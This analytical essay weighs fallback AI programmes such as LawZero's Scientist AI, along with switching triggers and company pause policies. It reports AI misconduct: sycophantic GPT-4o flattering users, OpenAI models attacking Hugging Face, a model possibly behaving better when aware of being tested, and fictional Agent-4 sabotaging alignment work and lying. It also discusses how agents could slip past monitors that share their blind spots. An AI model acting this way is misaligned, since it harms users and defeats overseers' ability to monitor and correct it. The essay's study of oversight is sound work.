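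Scientist AI would not be trained by rewarding results, so it should avoid the faults that such training can cause, such as learning to flatter people or cheat on a task. This is the best reason to think it would still work if the fast path failed.

Making an ordinary model smaller wouldn't give the same protection. Anthropic gave four of its models the same later stages of training and then audited them for misaligned behaviour. The larger models did better, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. But if the pattern is real, a small conventional model could misbehave more often than a large one, though it could probably do less damage.

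None of these designs removes the need for people to specify what they want. Suppose officials define safe operation of a power grid as avoiding blackouts and damage to equipment, but forget to protect hospitals when power runs short. An agent trained to meet that definition might cut off a hospital, and so might a controller proven to meet it. The error would be in the specification, so changing the AI wouldn't help.

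A different design also wouldn't stop people from misusing or stealing the fallback. Still, Wilson's view that Titan would fail if Atlas did seems too pessimistic when applied to a Scientist AI trained from scratch. It is more reasonable for a retrained copy of a current model.

### Money, and how far behind it leaves people

Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million, or roughly US$215 million, to LawZero. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are each spending many times that on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

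This comparison makes LawZero look worse off than it is. Most capital spending goes on buildings and equipment that last for years, and much of that equipment serves customers instead of training new models. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the strongest families of models, aren't among the four companies. LawZero also doesn't need to serve a billion users to test its method.

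LawZero's budget is a better guide. It started with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At about $20 million a year, the new commitment would last more than ten years. But LawZero wants a much larger staff, and Bengio expects a full-size model to cost billions.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, give some idea of how far a less well-funded effort falls behind. The best ones in December 2026 are Chinese and trail the leading companies' public models by some months. That is encouraging for a small programme, because having far less money doesn't have to mean falling decades behind.

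But LawZero would probably fall further behind than the Chinese developers, who are much bigger, mostly follow the fast path's methods, and can learn from the leading models' published outputs. LawZero would have to develop a different form of training for Scientist AI while catching up.

Comparing public models also understates the gap. Anthropic combines many tests into a single capability score. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from September scored 181.8 and one from November scored 186.3. A competitor that matched Fable 5.2 in December would therefore be about three months behind Anthropic's internal models.

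A lag of a few months now leaves a developer further behind than it used to, because progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of this in three of its four measures. On a combined index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. At that pace, a developer six months behind has about as much to catch up on as one that was a year behind in 2023.

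The leading companies could give the fallback more time by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which is very little for a fallback programme that needs years. Pachocki's proposal would help more, since each company would stop at an agreed level of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

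### Cheaper training runs

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods that get more out of the same computing power, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run.

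Discussing the figure, one commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. The figure does include the later stages of training as well as the first.

A small programme may be able to afford a run of that size. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. LawZero could pay for one such run with its new money if nothing went wrong and it spent little on anything else.

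But the final run is only part of the cost. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for reinforcement learning and to produce artificial training data. A company with enough computing power to test many ideas is more likely to find the ones that make the final run cheap.

Small experiments may not show which ideas are good. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. LawZero plans to begin with models of fewer than 10 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of about that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth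 of 10^26. Scientist AI could look disappointing at that size and still turn out well in a larger model, or the reverse.

The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so to keep out confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This precaution is sensible if the other developers are reckless, but a careful developer would also have to rediscover the same methods.

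Some of the most valuable methods, such as reinforcement learning, may not suit Scientist AI. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. But o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability measure, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes gains like this to large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better than both at predicting text but scored lower than o1, at 137.

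Better networks and data could carry over to Scientist AI, but this kind of training couldn't, because it is the part of the fast path that LawZero most wants to avoid. It is also a major source of recent progress, so LawZero would have to find another way to get those gains.

Cheap training could also help a careless developer as much as it helps LawZero, and governments would find it harder to identify everyone capable of training a dangerous model by watching for enormous data centres. The fallback could arrive sooner, but it could also have more systems to replace.

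### How capable it has to be

A full replacement for current AI agents would have to write software, use other people's tools and finish long tasks. It could be less capable than the newest model as long as it did the work that people could no longer manage without, but that standard rises as they come to depend on AI. A system as good as the agents of 2026 might be an adequate replacement in 2027 but not in 2031, if hospitals and companies had by then reorganised their work around much better agents.

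LawZero probably couldn't build such a replacement in time on its present budget if the leading companies kept up their current pace. Its chances would be much better if governments paid billions for a full-size model, or if the companies slowed down for several years.

A narrow tool has an easier job because its requirements change less. Titan had to be able to reach the Soviet Union, and improvements to Atlas didn't change that. Similarly, a controller that can run a water system safely today will probably still be able to do so in five years, however capable chatbots become. Guaranteed safe AI seems best suited to this kind of work, where engineers can describe the task precisely.

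Such tools could be ready much sooner, but they would replace only a small part of what general agents do. They are worth having where a failure would be especially harmful. They wouldn't be much help to a company that had to switch off an agent handling thousands of different tasks.

A checker such as LawZero's planned guardrail only has to be good at recognising harm, which is often easier than doing the agent's task, so LawZero could have a useful checker long before it had a replacement for the agent.

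Shared errors would be a serious problem for a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. A checker that shared the agent's misconceptions would approve harmful actions for the same reason.

A fairly weak checker can be valuable if its mistakes differ from those of the company's own monitor. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the company's monitor blocks 900. A second monitor based on a similar model might also block 900 by itself but miss 80 of the 100 that the first one missed, so those 80 would still get through. An independent checker that blocked only 600 by itself would let through 40 of those 100. It would also have to avoid blocking too many harmless actions, or people would turn it off.

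Kaplan expects the companies' monitors to improve along with the models they are based on. This keeps a monitor from falling behind the agent, but also makes it more likely to share the agent's blind spots. A separately trained Predictor would be less likely to share them but could fall behind, so there is good reason to use both. Even together, they might not be enough against a much more capable agent that looked for actions both would approve.

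A checker makes the fast path safer but can't replace it, so in the formula for the value of a fallback, it lowers the chance of needing one. That makes it a better first use of LawZero's money than attempting a full replacement. Using the checker daily would also show how accurate the Predictor was before anyone spent billions on a larger version, much as Klein wanted the Air Force to learn from cheap early tests.

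## Whether anyone would switch to the fallback

A company can withdraw an AI model within a day or so if an older one is ready to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, but their users moved to other models of the same kind. Moving users to a different kind of AI that does less would be much harder. Nobody has tried it, and none of the leading companies' safety policies appears to provide for it.

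### What a switching trigger needs

A trigger for switching needs a measurable signal, someone with the authority to act on it, a deadline for acting, and a working fallback.

Suppose a company's monitor watches its agent for harmful behaviour. Every month testers plant 100 harmful actions, and the monitor catches 92 on average. The company agrees that if the monitor catches fewer than 90, the head of safety has 48 hours to move customers to the fallback.

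This rule is clear, but it would cause many false alarms. Even if the monitor hadn't got worse, it would by chance catch fewer than 90 in about 18% of the tests, or roughly twice a year. If the company waited for two bad tests in a row, the chance of a false alarm in any two consecutive months would fall to about 3%. Two bad tests would still be almost certain if the monitor's real catch rate dropped to 80%, but by then the agent would have run for another month with a weak monitor. With a better fallback, the company loses less from a needless switch, so it can use a more sensitive trigger.

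Ordinary alarms can fall because the model is hiding more, so planted tests are a better signal, although a model might recognise them. A company could also agree to switch as soon as people can no longer check the system properly, without waiting for proof that it has misbehaved. The drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have been such a signal if OpenAI had set a minimum beforehand.

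Whoever orders the switch to the fallback shouldn't need permission from people whose sales depend on the fast system. The decision needs a deadline because people will probably dispute the evidence, and running one more test will always sound reasonable. The company should also decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

Keeping the fallback in working order is expensive, and someone has to keep paying for it while few people use it. The Air Force cancelled Navaho, its fallback for Atlas, before Atlas had worked. If the fallback normally serves 1% of the company's customers, it also needs about 100 times as much computing power on the day everyone moves to it. The company could reuse the chips from the system it had just stopped, but only if the fallback can run on them.

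### Two reversals with GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

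The switch was quick because one company controlled both versions, the old one had been in use a few days earlier, and users lost very little by going back to it.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by listening to some testers who felt, before the release, that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. That promise makes it easier to act on early warnings but leaves more room for argument about what counts as a warning.

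The earlier version was also not very independent of the faulty one. OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to the sycophancy by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Returning to the earlier version removed the new reward but not the general method of rewarding a model for answers people like. If that method had been the problem, the earlier version would have had the same problem.

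The other reversal came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, often because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI let paying customers choose it again. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for reasons other than safety, so we can't infer that users would also have resisted a switch made for safety. But they objected even though OpenAI was offering a more capable model. A safer fallback would probably be less capable, so people who had organised their work around the old system would have stronger reasons to complain. Giving them notice might help, as it may have done in February, but there might not be time if the system were dangerous.

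### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking users abroad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled all access to both models late that evening.

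Anthropic's other models kept running, according to Inosoft's *On official instructions, Anthropic Fable 5 is taken off the grid* (2026). Customers could go back to these models, which most had probably been using a few days earlier. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos from the start because of fears about cyberattacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Most customers therefore probably waited nearly three weeks longer for a better model, and Anthropic lost the sales it would have made in that time. The same order would have been far more disruptive a year later, after businesses had rebuilt their work around Fable.

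Anthropic thought the order might result from a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process for this set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

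This is the best evidence that someone outside a company can stop a leading AI model overnight, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company would switch to a fallback. The order was about who could use the models, and the government let them return once it was satisfied with the changes. Customers were waiting for a repair, and Anthropic never had to consider building its models another way.

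### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

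On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Astra hadn't taken part in the attack, so OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down, and it's hard to know whether either would have been enough alone. The company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

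The new monitoring rules come quite close to a proper trigger. They cover reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

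If everything went to plan, the pause would therefore come within about an hour. The teams have to justify continuing rather than stopping, which is the right default when the evidence is unclear. Carrying out the order to pause should take much less than an hour. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

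An agent that is good at hacking can do a lot of damage even in an hour, so the rules also depend on isolating the model well enough to contain it while people decide.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. Forlini reports that experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also says the new security work was very costly and delayed its research.

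After the pause, OpenAI continued on the same path. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the critical threshold but had adequate safeguards for release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning about Astra. In that time OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and in its tests Astra respected restrictions far more often than Sol. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements itself and decided whether it had met them.

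### What the companies promise

Anthropic weakened its commitments when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions required it to put specified safeguards in place as its models became more capable, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that it had committed to pausing development. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out safety standards for the whole industry but states that Anthropic can't commit to following them alone.

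Anthropic's reason is the same as in the race model. If one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic does commit to delaying in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, meaning ones that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

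- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

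Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and might matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy gives a designated officer authority to approve relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. But the board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic has published nine versions in less than three years. The company could therefore easily drop a trigger for pausing just when pausing would hurt it.

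OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has required safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the critical level. According to The Decoder, an internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides. Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to pause at that level while it worked out further protections. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to critical capabilities, so it had to work out much of its response after Astra set off the warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

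Under Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development or release, or take extra steps to keep it below the dangerous level. The September 2025 version focuses on reviewing the safety case before a model's release, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

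All three companies have written rules for delaying or protecting their next model. None appears to name another kind of AI it would develop instead, or to require a return to an older model.

Companies can do more than their policies require. Dario Amodei said that the six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was a precaution, not a response to an incident. He could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The decision has a date and a person in charge, but no measurable standard that outsiders could check.

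*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, after already moving dozens. They will work on making the main path safer. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't panic about a short delay. The rise doesn't show much more than that, because rumours that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in codebreaking may also have pushed the shares up.

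### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The most detailed account of a company turning back is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes an American company called OpenBrain, whose best model, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research by the autumn of 2027. Agent-4 reasons in numbers that people can't read, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment. An employee leaks the researchers' concerns to the press.

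The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model and makes its copies communicate in English. Researchers use these messages to catch it lying. The company shuts it down, goes back to an older model it trusts more, and trains a series of new models that reason in readable English. They are less capable than Agent-4 at first but later overtake it.

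For this to work, OpenBrain needs several things to go right:

- People outside the small group running the project learn about the evidence.
- The evidence persuades the officials, although it isn't yet conclusive.
- Someone has the authority to shut the model down, and does so before it escapes.
- An older model is still available, and people have good reason to trust it.
- OpenBrain is far enough ahead to lose some time. Its Chinese rival is only about two months behind, so the US government also gives it computing power taken from other American companies.
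- Researchers can quickly make a readable model that is nearly as good as the unreadable one.

OpenBrain has never released Agent-4 to the public. Its customers use a weaker model, so they have no reason to protest when Agent-4 disappears. A company whose most dangerous system was also its main product would face complaints like those OpenAI received about GPT-4o, but from hospitals and businesses as well. This is a good argument for setting the trigger to go off before release.

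Some of these conditions look more realistic now than they did in 2025. OpenAI has stopped important training runs, and the US government has forced a company to withdraw its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees. Outsiders might therefore hear about a problem without a leak. But models' reasoning is getting harder to read, which makes it less likely that researchers could quickly build a readable replacement.

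Kokotajlo and colleagues present the slowdown ending as a way people might muddle through with caution and luck, not as a recommendation. That ending also leaves enormous power with the small committee in charge of the AI. OpenBrain falls back on a more readable language model of its own, so the story supports keeping the main path inspectable more than it supports a separate programme like LawZero's.

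### Whether a fallback needs an enforceable halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should ban the development of superintelligence and enforce the ban internationally. Someone who agrees with them could say that a fallback would achieve little without such a ban, because a company that switches stops only its own system and could lose customers to competitors that carry on.

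Suppose five companies run similarly dangerous systems, and each has a 50% chance of stopping voluntarily. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is about 3%. If a good fallback raises each company's chance to 80%, the chance that all five stop rises to about 33%, which still leaves a 67% chance that at least one dangerous system keeps running. In reality the decisions wouldn't be independent, because each company would be more willing to stop if it knew the others had to. An enforceable rule would give it that assurance.

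The reply is that a replacement makes stopping less disruptive, so governments would be more likely to order a halt and affected organisations would lobby less hard against it. The June withdrawal fits this argument, since the government acted when Fable was only days old and customers still had Anthropic's other models. But the government may have been concerned enough about national security to act anyway.

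I think this reply is right about the politics, but governments might still treat the fallback as a condition for the halt. Companies could then say each year that the safer system wasn't ready, and carry on. A trigger for stopping a dangerous system should therefore apply whether or not the fallback works.

A fallback can be useful even without an enforceable halt, depending on the kind of failure. If an AI system flatters its users or gives unreliable medical advice, a hospital can protect its own patients by switching, even if other hospitals don't. If a system could escape and cause a global disaster, one company's switch helps much less. A halt matters most for this kind of failure, which is also the kind LawZero and its supporters most want a fallback to help with.

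The leading companies are now asking for something between voluntary restraint and a full halt. Amodei considers pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants a law to slow it down, which would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to Nolan.

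OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on the same day that developers agree on a series of capability limits. At each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. They want the first check to test how well people can monitor the model, which would make loss of oversight the signal. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass. The companies would also have to agree on who could order a pause.

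Either plan could give a fallback programme somewhat more time, but neither would make anyone switch to it.

Enforcement would also be much harder for open-weight models. The Commerce Department could stop Fable within hours because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world may have copies, and an order to the developer won't remove them. A halt would have to come before the weights were published, or reach everyone with enough computing power to run the model.
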